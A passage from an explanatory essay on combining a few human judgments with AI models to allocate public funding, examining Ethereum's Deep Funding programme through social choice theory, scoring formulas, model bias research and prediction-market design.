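# Turning Many Human Judgments into Public Funding and Allocation Decisions with the Help of AI

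## The problem: more decisions than people can judge

Governments, foundations and online communities often have to divide a limited resource, such as money, food or organs for transplant, among many candidates. Such a division is called an *allocation*. Usually an official decides, a committee reads the applications, or people vote. Over the past few years, language models have added to these options. They are AI systems that learn from text and can read proposals and answer questions about them. A designer can now collect a limited number of human judgments and let a model or a formula extend them to the whole allocation, or let the model decide without human judgments.

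Deep Funding is a programme that divides money among the open-source software projects on which Ethereum, a public blockchain, depends. A recent round had 98 candidates, which *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of that round's voting tool, describes as far more than any one person knows in depth. Comparing every candidate with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,753 for 98 candidates. In an earlier round, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), the median time for one comparison was 2.8 minutes when the two projects were similar and 1.3 minutes when they came from a more varied set. These times are rough, since the analysis inferred them from the gaps between votes. At 2.8 minutes per comparison, one person would need about 222 hours, or five and a half full working weeks, to give the organisers a single opinion on each pair. The number of pairs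 grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so a thousand candidates would make 499,500 pairs and take more than 23,000 hours.

Jurors don't have to compare every pair, though, because some answers follow from others. If a juror (a person who carefully judges a small sample of cases) thinks A deserves twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, then A should get six times as much as C. If people's answers were exact, a chain of 97 such comparisons would be enough to determine the *weight* of all 98 candidates (each one's share of the total, with the shares adding up to 1), and would take about four and a half hours. But people's answers are inexact and contradict one another, so the time needed is somewhere between an afternoon and several weeks.

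### Three ways to respond

An organisation can appoint a committee, a small group that reads the cases and decides by discussion, scoring or vote. Its members can question an applicant, notice what the form left out, and answer for the result afterwards. But a committee with too many cases has to read each one faster or split them up so that different people judge different candidates.

Delegation to AI means that a model's output decides, or nearly decides, who gets the resource. This is cheap. For the Deep Funding round with 98 candidates, the developer of the voting tool had a small language model check 13,099 links between projects and software they might rely on, searching the code for signs that a link was only indirect. The job took hours and cost ten to fifteen dollars. Anyone can check those answers in the code, but whether a project deserves money is a different sort of question,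 and a low price per answer doesn't show whose idea of what deserves money the answers reflect.

Jurors can also answer only a sample of the questions. An *aggregation rule*, a fixed procedure that turns many people's judgments into one result, then produces the weights from their answers. The rule may be a simple average, or a statistical model that learns from the sample and predicts the answers nobody gave. In the design called distilled human judgment, it is a contest among models that answer every question and are scored on how well they match jurors' answers to a few.

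These approaches mix in practice. For example, a committee may see an AI score before it opens a file, and a formula may use numbers that a committee chose.

### Preferences and judgments

Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual inputs into collective decisions, distinguishes preferences, such as "I want this," from judgments, such as "This contributed more," which can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the best-known argument for pooling judgments, a theorem about juries that Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that there is a fact to find, that each juror has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and that the jurors err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror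 is right 60% of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a jury of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

The result reverses when jurors are right less than half the time, and a larger jury then does worse. Extra jurors also add little if they don't judge independently, because a hundred people who all follow a few opinion leaders know no more than the leaders do. Independence needs particular attention when AI is involved. A hundred jurors who read the same AI-written summary before voting may not be independent, and the same is true of a hundred runs of one model.

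Averaging numbers works for a similar reason: guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of a competition at a livestock show, where entrants guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected some slips. The 787 guesses had a mean of 1,197 pounds, which was also the ox's weight.

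Galton himself preferred the median, or middle guess, which at 1,208 pounds was slightly less accurate than the mean. Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes a letter from the same year in which Galton explained why, using the examples of a jury setting damages and a committee fixing a sum of money. Galton thought each member should have equal authority, but an average gives power to "cranks", as Pearson quotes him in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, "in proportion to their crankiness". Suppose four members of a committee propose grants of £10,000, £12,000, £12,000 and £15,000, and a fifth proposes £200,000. The mean is £49,800, more than three times what any of the other four wanted. The median is £12,000, and a majority could object that any other figure is too high or too low.

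Unlike the ox's weight, the size of a grant has no correct value independent of what people think. The £200,000 might be a mistake, a sign of real need or an attempt to raise the result, but it changes the average by the same amount in each case.

Many allocation questions involve both judgment and preference. Deciding which of two projects contributed more to Ethereum depends on facts, such as how much other software relies on each, and on what one thinks Ethereum is for. *Lessons from Building Verdict* suggests that Deep Funding's jurors disagreed partly for philosophical reasons and partly because the task was hard. Averaging works well when people disagree because a task is hard, but when they disagree about values, it hides the disagreement and produces a compromise that perhaps nobody holds. David Gasquez, who took part in Deep Funding, proposes in his notes, *Deep Funding*, that developers,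 funders and users might each keep their own set of weights.

When judgments depend on one another, majority votes on them can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a city council that must decide whether to build a bridge and state its reasons. Suppose the three councillors agree to build only if the city can afford the bridge and the environmental damage is acceptable. One accepts both claims, another accepts only that the city can afford it, and the third accepts only that the damage is acceptable. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, but two of the three councillors oppose building because each rejects one of the claims. The council would therefore build the bridge if it voted on the reasons, but not if it voted directly on the bridge.

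### Ways of asking

A *ranking* puts all the candidates in order. It carries a lot of information, since one ranking of 98 projects answers all 4,753 pairwise questions at once, but few people can produce an honest one. Even choosing a top three made some Deep Funding jurors anxious, because they felt that they ought to know the whole list first. In an *approval* vote people tick every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidates with the most ticks win. That is quick, but a tick for something indispensable counts the same as a tick for something merely decent. (Where the winners share a budget, it can also leave a large minority with nothing, a problem that proportional voting rules address.)

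In a *pairwise comparison*, a juror judges which of two candidates deserves more, and sometimes how many times more. Deep Funding's organisers chose this method so that jurors could consider two projects at a time instead of working out weights for dozens. Asking how many times more is contentious. A funder needs something like it, because a ranking alone doesn't determine how to split the money. But people may use the numbers differently, and Gasquez's *Deep Funding* favours asking only which project deserves more. People may also use grades differently. A group can give each candidate the median of its members' grades, so that A, B, B, E and E make a B, but the result means little if one member's B is another's D.

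In a paper of 1899, which Pearson also describes, Galton proposed a way to estimate the median amount that committee members want without asking them to name a figure. The committee picks two sums, say £100 and £200, and holds three shows of hands: for less than the lower sum, for something in between, and for more than the upper. Suppose 30% want less than £100 and 20% want more than £200. If the members' private figures follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, £100 lies 0.52 standard deviations below the median and £200 lies 0.84 above it, which puts the median at about £138. Members only have to answer an easy question, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which they did not vote on.

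### What Arrow's theorem rules out

However one asks, someone has to choose the aggregation rule, and there is a famous limit on the choice. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with two or more people and at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. The rule must accept any combination of rankings, always return a consistent order, follow every unanimous preference, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person's preferences always prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces the trouble with three voters:

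| Voter | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each option loses to another by majority vote. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins, but if it starts with B against C, A wins.

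Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can meet all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. People's rankings often have some structure. If the options lie along one scale, such as the size of a budget, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people never goes in a circle, and the median voter's favourite wins. Many common voting rules, such as the Borda count, drop the condition about ranking two options in isolation. The Borda count awards points by position on each ballot and always produces an order, though a voter can sometimes help a favourite by dishonestly putting its strongest rival last. Arrow's proof also applies only to rankings. Grades and measured amounts carry more information, and rules that use them can avoid the theorem's limits if one person's grades or amounts are comparable with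 another's, which is a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* concludes that no single method is best in all situations.

A program that fits weights to pairwise answers uses a method of this kind for resolving conflicts, and it always returns an order, which can be misleading. Given the three voters above, any such program that treats all voters equally and all options equally must assign each option a weight of one third. These equal weights look like indifference, although none of the three voters is indifferent.

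### Control of direction

Deep Funding's slogan was "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", and many systems make some version of that promise. *Control of direction* is people's power to set what an allocation aims at, to see it change when their judgments change, and to overrule it. Five questions help to establish how much of it people have, and they apply to a committee nearly as well as to a model:

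1. Who frames the question and the list of candidates?
2. How far does the result move when judgments change?
3. Can people see the consequence before it is final?
4. Who can overrule it?
5. Who chooses and replaces the model?

The example of the council and its bridge shows how much a decision can depend on how the question is framed, and a bad list of candidates does as much harm as a badly chosen question. Deep Funding's original voting tool asked maintainers, the programmers who look after a project, to compare vital components with formatting packages and test libraries. *Lessons from Building Verdict* calls the task absurd, and careful voting couldn't have made up for the bad list.

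One can measure how much a result depends on people's answers by changing some of them and running the rule again. Social choice theorists have a minimum standard for two-way votes, called positive responsiveness: if some voters switch towards an option and nobody else changes, the result must not swing against it, and a tie must break in its favour. At the other extreme, an "imposed" rule returns the same ranking whatever people think. Checking whether the result agrees with people's views is a poor substitute for testing whether it changes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member with no opinions who adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three he is always on the winning side, but he has no control over the result. Likewise, a model that agrees with jurors nine times out of ten may have learned from them, but it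 may also have drawn on the same sources, or the jurors may have copied it.

A single judgment can also change the result too much. One Deep Funding juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a coding tool. Combined with everyone else's answers, that rating gave Solidity roughly a quarter of all the money. The juror may have meant 999 literally or just "a lot more". The rating tool didn't show the results as jurors answered, so the juror had no chance to notice the effect and reconsider.

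The power to overrule is useful only if people have the time and knowledge to use it. In the newer tool, Verdict, maintainers saw a table of the software their project relied on, with weights suggested by AI, and changed those they thought were wrong. They corrected perhaps four to seven entries, where they might once have faced 70. Some corrections were substantial. One maintainer argued for much more weight on an item because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about. But the low number of corrections doesn't show whether the suggestions were nearly right or people leave a number alone unless it is glaringly wrong.

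Verdict displayed an AI recommendation beside each pair of projects. The developer based it on weights that Gasquez had worked out and instructed the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. The developer invited other model builders to contribute alternatives, but none had done so when the account appeared. Jurors could disagree with the recommendation, but they could not choose which model produced it or compare it with another model's.

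## Deep Funding: how a few hundred comparisons are meant to steer many models

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained the reasoning behind Deep Funding in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. He began with the familiar complaint that, because one vote rarely changes the outcome, few voters think hard about theirs and many copy someone influential. He suggested asking people for far less information, perhaps a few hundred bits in all, and having them think carefully about each one. AI systems would then compete to extend those answers to all the decisions people don't have time to make.

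For dividing a fund, the idea comes down to four steps:

1. The organisers list the candidates. Jurors compare a small sample of pairs and say which of the two deserves more, and how many times more.
2. Anyone can submit a complete list of weights. They can produce it with a language model, a statistical model, their own judgment or any mixture of these.
3. A formula scores each list by how far it departs from the jurors' answers. The organisers keep some answers secret until submissions close, so that nobody can win by copying them.
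4. The best-fitting list, or mix of lists, becomes the allocation, and it covers the pairs that no juror saw.

Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), an overview from a platform that funds open-source software, reports about 40,000 links between projects in the first round. Buterin provided $250,000, of which $170,000 was for the projects. The other $80,000, nearly a third of the money, was for the people who built the models, with $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for open-source models.

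A few hundred answers from jurors might be enough if the jurors only have to choose among lists that other people have written. Putting 98 projects in order takes about 511 bits of information, and an answer to "which of these two?" supplies at most one bit, so a few hundred answers can't determine the whole order. Picking the best of 30 submitted lists takes only about five bits. This makes the jurors' job much easier, but they can only choose from the lists people submit.

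### The case against one AI in charge

Buterin expected many groups to take the simpler approach of writing people's wishes into the instructions of a single language model and letting it decide, and he thought this would often work well enough. But he objected to using it for institutions that have to last, which he thinks need *credible neutrality*. Buterin (2020) explained in the essay *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* that a mechanism has this property if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. For example, a rule that pays two coins to whoever adds a block to the blockchain is credibly neutral, but one that pays Bob a thousand coins because he has written a lot of code isn't, even if Bob deserves them.

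The essay gives four conditions:

- **No specific people or outcomes in the rules.** Most of the information in the result should come from the participants.
- **Open code that anyone can check.** The public should be able to verify that the organisers followed the rules, even where the participants' inputs stay private.
- **Simplicity.** With fifty adjustable settings, a designer can probably find a combination that favours a friend. With one or two, that is much harder.
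- **Few changes.** A designer who writes a rule years in advance can't know whom it will favour, but one who revises it every few months can.

In 2025 Buterin judged that language models met none of four criteria. Training gives them preferences about particular people and outcomes, publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal those preferences, the models are enormously complex, and their owners replace them every few months.

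His example of a built-in preference hasn't held up well. It came from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes and calculated "exchange rates" from the choices. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied a higher value for lives in Pakistan than in China, and a higher value for lives in China than in the United States. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries with a neutral option added, and GPT-4o then consistently treated the lives as equal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries also shift with the setting in which people use them. Together, these results are poor evidence of a fixed preference for Pakistan. They don't much strengthen the case for using a single model, though, because if the wording can change the answer, whoever writes the instructions has a great deal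 of power.

Deep Funding only partly meets the conditions. Anyone can read the scoring formula and redo the arithmetic, and builders can replace their models without changing the rules. But the rules also include specific people and projects. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' update on a $350,000 round, the winning model from an earlier contest picked 80 of 201 new projects as candidates. The organisers removed some by hand, then added Deep Funding's own software so that the programme could help to pay for itself. Three named people decide which jurors' comparisons count. One of them, Devansh Mehta, also runs the round and helped to design its market. The organisers acknowledge that this committee has significant power and have asked for advice on how to set it up.

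They have also changed the rules a good deal since the first contest, including the formula that turns jurors' answers into weights, how they score submissions and where the winners' money comes from. That is reasonable for a young experiment, and Buterin had allowed for it, writing that neutrality is never total and that an imperfectly neutral mechanism can be worth using until someone finds a better one.

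### Whether many models cancel one another's biases

Instead of a single AI, Buterin proposes a simple set of rules under which many AIs compete, "all with their own different biases". Combining their answers would help if the biases differ, because biases in different directions cancel, but any bias they all share would remain. If ten people submit lists dividing up the money, and every list gives an obscure but essential library less than 1%, any average of the lists will also give it less than 1%, even if the jurors think it deserves 3%.

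Language models have both kinds. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models from nine companies and found some gender bias in most of them, but its strength and even its direction varied, so combining models could cancel much of it. A preference for the familiar is more consistent. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models built for step-by-step reasoning all favoured popular answers on multiple-choice questions, though the reasoning models did so least. In one family of open models, a 64-fold increase in size improved accuracy without reducing this bias. Newer models may do better, and a multiple-choice quiz is very different from a funding decision, but the bias is a concern for a programme that exists partly to find important software that few people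 have heard of.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If that holds for funding, a contest that rewards accuracy will tend to select models that are wrong about the same projects.

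Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even closer match. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. I'd be careful with that comparison, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently said something close to 50% every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one should expect, given that some questions are hard for everybody.

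In the closest thing to a direct test, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues built markets where language models bet on questions with two possible answers. If the errors of N traders have an average correlation of ρ, the traders carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.70, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent traders, and their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone. The correlation between models from four different families was 0.40. At that correlation, the formula gives 2.2 independent traders for ten models and only 2.5 for an unlimited number.

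Much of the overlap seems to come from a late stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers people prefer. In one family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Begin and colleagues mixed small models and used questions about common misconceptions, which probably made errors coincide more than usual. Still, mixing models helped much less than the number of traders would suggest.

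Deep Funding has a jury, which these markets lacked. A builder who notices that jurors value obscure libraries more highly than the models do can submit a corrected list and win. An open contest can therefore remove a bias the models share, but only if the bias shows up in the jurors' sample and the jurors don't have it themselves. That makes it risky to show jurors an AI recommendation before they answer, as the Verdict tool does. Kim and colleagues found that when a model grades other models' answers without an answer key, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. Jurors who follow the AI recommendation could likewise reward models that share its mistakes.

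### How the formula scores a list

The original contest scored a list by comparing ratios. If a juror says that project *i* deserves *r* times as much as project *j*, and a list gives them weights *wᵢ* and *wⱼ*, the score is

score = Σ [ln(*wᵢ* / *wⱼ*) − ln *r*]²

with one term for every comparison. Lower is better. Taking logarithms makes "twice as much" and "half as much" equally far from "the same", and a list that doubles a juror's ratio pays the same penalty whether the ratio was 2 or 200. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so finding the best weights becomes an ordinary least-squares problem.

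Suppose jurors say that A deserves 2 times as much as B, B deserves 3 times as much as C, and A deserves 4 times as much as C. These answers can't all be right, since the first two imply that A deserves 6 times as much as C. No list can score zero, but some come closer than others:

| Weights of A, B and C | A ÷ B | B ÷ C | A ÷ C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors' answers | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
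| 55.8%, 32.0%, 12.2% (best fit) | 1.75 | 2.62 | 4.58 | 0.05 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.67 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 |

The best fit spreads the contradiction evenly across the three answers. The answers are inconsistent by a factor of 1.5, so each fitted ratio differs from the corresponding answer by a factor of about 1.14, the cube root of 1.5. The 60/30/10 list matches two of the three answers exactly, while the 50/30/20 list matches none.

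Choosing a mix instead of a single winner is attractive because a list that is wrong overall may still be right about C. An average that puts 78% on the 60/30/10 list and 22% on the 50/30/20 list gives weights of 57.8%, 30% and 12.2%, which score 0.07 and beat both lists.

Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, found that no individual juror preferred project A to B, B to C, and C to A, but that jurors did contradict themselves about how much better one project was than another. A juror might rate A at 3 times B and B at 2 times C, which would put A at 6 times C, but then rate A at only 2 times C.

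### When one answer is far out

If the juror who compared B with C had said "30 times" instead of "3 times", the best fit would be 42.8% for A, 52.8% for B and 4.3% for C. B would then rank above A, although the only juror who compared the two directly said that A was worth twice as much.

This happens because the formula squares the errors, so an answer's influence on the result grows in proportion to its distance from the fit. *Huber loss* limits that influence. One contestant, Umer Farooq, gives the formula in his entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The penalty for an error *u* is ½*u*² when |*u*| is at most some threshold δ, and δ(|*u*| − ½δ) beyond it. Small errors are still squared, but past the threshold the penalty grows linearly, so an answer that is far off has no more influence than one just over the threshold.

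Huber loss wouldn't rescue the example above, however. With one answer per pair, nothing shows which of the three is the odd one out. It could be the "30 times", but a juror who underrated A against C would produce the same contradiction. The organisers need several answers to the same question, or enough overlapping comparisons to do the same work. Suppose, then, that three jurors judge each pair. They all agree on A against B (2 times) and on A against C (4 times), and two of them say that B deserves 3 times as much as C. The table shows the weights of A, B and C for different answers from the last juror, with δ set at 0.5:

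| Last juror on B ÷ C | Squared errors | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.8%, 32.0%, 12.2% | 55.8%, 32.0%, 12.2% |
| 30 | 52.4%, 38.7%, 8.9% | 55.2%, 33.3%, 11.5% |
| 3,000 | 42.8%, 52.8%, 4.3% | 55.2%, 33.3%, 11.5% |

With squared errors, one juror in nine can put B ahead of A by naming a big enough number, but Huber loss gives the same result whether that juror says 30 or 3,000. As δ gets smaller, the method behaves more like Galton's median, which also limits the influence of cranks. Like the median, Huber loss would discount the best answer if the juror who said 3,000 were the only one who understood the software.

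Someone also has to choose δ and decide whether to use Huber loss at all. According to Gasquez's notes, *Deep Funding*, the choice of formula has a very large effect on what projects receive, and there is no settled process for making it. In the pilot, which used Huber loss, one project ended up with 30%, which the jurors themselves didn't find reasonable.

For the later contest that Farooq entered, the organisers used Huber loss to turn the jurors' answers into a reference list of weights, and scored each submission by adding up the absolute differences between its weights and the reference weights. This makes errors on large projects count for more. Giving 0.2% to a project that should get 0.1% is an error of a factor of two, which the original formula would penalise heavily in every comparison that included the project. Under the newer scoring, it adds only 0.001 to the total, one-fiftieth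 of the penalty for giving 35% to a project that should get 30%. That makes sense if the aim is to put as many dollars as possible in the right place, but a small project's whole income may depend on an error that hardly affects anyone's score.

### Passing money on to dependencies

Deep Funding tries to pay open-source projects and the projects they rely on. It treats the software as a graph, with Ethereum at the top, the projects it relies on directly (the *seed nodes*) below it, and each seed node's own dependencies below that. Every link has a weight, and the weights under each project add up to 1.

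A project's *originality score* is the share of the credit that belongs to its own work, and it determines how much money the project keeps. In *Deep Funding: A Prediction Market For Open Source Dependencies*, Elizabeth Yeung, Clément Lesaege and Devansh Mehta suggest 0.2 for the web browser Brave, because its developers built it on Google's Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, which relies on little else.

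Take go-ethereum, a program that people use to run the Ethereum network, and suppose it has a weight of 0.1 in the $350,000 round. It attracts $35,000. With an originality score of 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000, which its dependencies divide according to their own weights. A library with 30% of the credit among them gets $2,100. In general, the library's payment from this source is

total fund × project's weight × (1 − originality) × library's weight within the project

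A library that several projects use collects a payment from each.

Because the formula multiplies, an error in one number affects everything below it. If the originality score drops from 80% to 60%, go-ethereum loses a quarter of its money, while each of its dependencies gets twice as much. The score affects the dependencies' funding far more than the project's, but the dependencies are less likely to have anyone checking it. Gitcoin also warns that the graph can miss research, documentation and community work, and that projects might invent unnecessary dependencies to collect more money.

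### From a contest to a market

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta proposed replacing the contest with a *prediction market*, where people trade claims whose payout depends on a later result and the prices act as forecasts. In the contest, a builder could enter several models and collect a prize for whichever happened to do well, and everybody had to submit weights for every project. Traders in a market stake money on their opinions and can trade only on the projects they know. Their profits come from other traders and from the money the organisers put in to start trading, so nobody has to fund a new prize each time.

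Traders bet on the weight the jurors will give each seed project. Each project has a token that pays out that weight in dollars, so a token bought for 3 cents pays 5 cents if the jurors give the project 5%. Since the weights add up to 1, a complete set of tokens always pays $1. Anyone can buy or sell a complete set at that price, which keeps the token prices adding up to roughly $1. When the round ends, the prices become the weights. This differs from *futarchy*, in which a group picks whichever option a market expects to do most for an agreed metric such as income. Here the market forecasts the jurors' opinions, which no outside event can prove wrong.

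Jurors can't judge everything, so the design needs a way to price the questions they never reach. For originality scores, suppose there are 98 projects and the jurors will assess ten of them, but nobody knows which ten. A trader can pay $1 for 98 *conditional tokens*, one per project. The ten tokens for assessed projects will pay 10 cents each, and the rest will pay nothing. The trader can split any token into an UP token, whose share of the payout equals the project's originality score, and a DOWN token, which gets the remainder. If the jurors give a project a score of 80%, UP gets 8 of the 10 cents and DOWN gets 2.

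Traders pay for UP and DOWN in that project's conditional tokens, not in dollars. If the jurors skip the project, both the tokens paid and the tokens bought are worthless, so nobody gains or loses from the trade. A trader can therefore ignore the chance of a skip and consider only the score the jurors would give if they assessed the project. Since any project might be chosen, traders have a reason to get all of them right. Yeung and her co-authors compare them to students who have to revise the whole course because they don't know what will be on the exam. The market for dependencies combines the two designs. Its tokens pay out according to the weights jurors give to a project's dependencies, provided that the jurors assess that project.

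This reasoning depends on choosing the ten projects at random, as the proposal acknowledges. But it also has jurors look at projects whose prices swing a lot or show signs of manipulation, and lets people pay for an assessment. That would undermine the reasoning, because if jurors mostly check projects that someone suspects of being overpriced, sensible traders will base prices on the score they expect a suspicious project to get, and an honest project that nobody checks will be priced too low.

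The proposal also considers biased jurors. Let *w* be the weight that a project truly deserves, which nobody can measure, and let *b* be the amount by which the jurors can be expected to overrate it. The token then pays *w* + *b* on average. Suppose a well-known project deserves 5%, but traders can foresee that its name will impress the jurors and lead them to give it 8%. Traders will buy the token until it costs 8 cents, and anyone who trades on the deserved weight will lose money to those who predict the jury. Random mistakes don't affect the price, because nobody can predict them. The authors call the market a "denoisifier" because it removes this noise from the jurors' scores, but any bias that traders can foresee goes into the price, even for projects that the jurors never assess.

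Their remedy is to choose the jurors late or keep their names secret, so that traders can't work out *b* and have to estimate *w* instead. I think this solves only part of the problem. Secrecy hides the quirks of particular jurors, but traders still know that the jury will consist of Ethereum developers, and the organisers have published hundreds of comparisons from earlier jurors. Traders can therefore learn whatever jurors tend to have in common. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from the jury. If developers give more to security tools because they care about security, a price that reflects this lets people steer the allocation, as Buterin intended. The mathematics doesn't separate that preference from a tendency to be impressed by famous names, because both are part of *b*.

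A project might also try to buy itself a better result. In an example from the organisers' update, a project buys its own UP token until the price implies 100% originality, so that it can keep all its money. If the jurors then say 80%, each token pays 80 cents and the project loses up to 20 cents on it, which goes to the traders who bet against it. The organisers conclude that attempts to cheat attract honest traders and make the system stronger. But the project also gains funding. In the go-ethereum example, moving the score from 80% to 100% is worth $7,000, so at a loss of 20 cents a token, the scheme pays off unless the project has to buy more than 35,000 tokens. It might well have to in a busy market, but it might not in a quiet one or in the last few minutes before the market closes. Gasquez lists last-minute manipulation among the design's open problems.

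Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it or pay for a jury assessment, which can then override the market price. This lets people overrule the models, though it is easier for a project with money than for a volunteer who maintains a small library.

The market also needs starting prices, which came from AI. For the seed projects, the organisers used the model that had won the earlier contest, so jurors had at least some say in the prices. For the thousands of dependencies, the developer of Verdict had a language model compare pairs and fitted weights to its answers. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, collecting starting weights from people would have meant doing all the work in advance, and good starting weights should give reasonable results even if few people trade. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that if nobody trades on a dependency and no juror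 reviews it, its funding depends on the language model's first guess.

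## Deep Funding in use: what jurors, models and markets did

Deep Funding's organisers have tried the design twice. A trial in 2025 covered 45 repositories (the online folders where projects keep their code), all from three associations of Ethereum developers. A larger round followed, with $350,000 for 98 repositories and the software they rely on.

In the trial, jurors saw two random repositories, said which was more valuable to Ethereum, and gave a multiplier. Published totals for the number of comparisons range from 407 to about 700, mostly because they count different things:

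| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 611 | Votes up to the end of March 2025: 402 between projects that Ethereum relies on directly, and 209 between pieces of software that those projects rely on |
| About 650 | Comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months, by the count of Verdict's developer |
| 628 | Comparisons in the organisers' public file |
| 407 | The part of that file that contestants had for building and checking their models |
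| About 700 | The organisers' round figure for the trial |

In the replies to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a reader asked about the mismatch. An organiser answered that the count of 407 excluded the comparisons that decided the final ranking, and that more were in reserve. The excluded comparisons are presumably the other 221, and the reserve may account for the figure of 700.

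### How far jurors agreed

Among the direct dependencies, 60 pairs of projects received exactly two votes, and the two jurors picked the same project 63% of the time. Among the lower-level software, 28 pairs received exactly two votes, and the jurors agreed 89% of the time. Jurors choosing at random would agree half the time. With so few pairs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74% for direct dependencies and from 73% to 96% for lower-level software.

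The direct dependencies were all important Ethereum software, while the lower level ranged from critical libraries to scripting utilities. The 89% is therefore mainly evidence that jurors can tell critical software from minor tools. The harder comparisons matter more for allocating money, because a funder can't guess their answers in advance.

If each pair has a right answer, and each juror independently finds it with probability *p*, two jurors agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 63% then implies that a juror is right about 76% of the time, and agreement of 89% implies about 94%. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority of three jurors who are each right 76% of the time would be right about 85% of the time, so adding jurors would be worthwhile. But to the extent that jurors disagreed about what Ethereum needs, there was no right answer, and a third juror could not make the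 result more accurate.

Jurors also gave much larger multipliers than their combined answers supported. The median multiplier was 5, but the median ratio between projects was only 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the comparisons. *Lessons from Building Verdict* concludes that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold, partly because they had no guidance on what a reasonable multiplier was.

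Exaggeration probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose every juror sincerely says "5 times", but 76% favour project A and 24% favour project B. If the fit uses squared errors, as the original contest did, it averages the logarithms, and the fitted ratio is 5^(0.76 − 0.24), or about 2.3. Disagreement over which project is better would then account for most of the drop from 5 to 1.8. Showing jurors the consequences of their numbers might correct exaggerated answers, such as one juror's 999, which moved about a quarter of the funding to Solidity, but it would do much less to resolve disagreement.

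The choice of formula also mattered. The 30% allocation in the pilot went to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents in which developers set out changes and standards. That allocation used Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme answers. When one contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* fitted 374 of the trial's comparisons with squared errors instead, the same repository got 17%. The two calculations didn't use exactly the same comparisons, so the formula may not explain the whole gap, which would be worth about $46,000 to the repository in a $350,000 fund.

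The jury's designers had disagreed about how long jurors should think, suggesting anything from five seconds to ten minutes a pair. For the direct dependencies, thinking time had no visible relation to the size of the multiplier. For the lower-level software, the slower of two jurors on the same pair usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely a different winner. These results don't establish whether jurors should make more and faster judgments, because nobody assigned the times at random, jurors may have slowed down for harder pairs, some of the time went on typing explanations, and there was no independent measure of a good answer. In the next round, the organisers told jurors to expect 2 to 20 minutes a question and to prefer a few well-explained answers to many without reasons.

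### The trial's contest and market

The model contest drew 30 entries, and the winner's weights determined how money was divided among the 45 repositories. The organisers offered $30,000 for models and another $20,000 for ideas that improved the competition.

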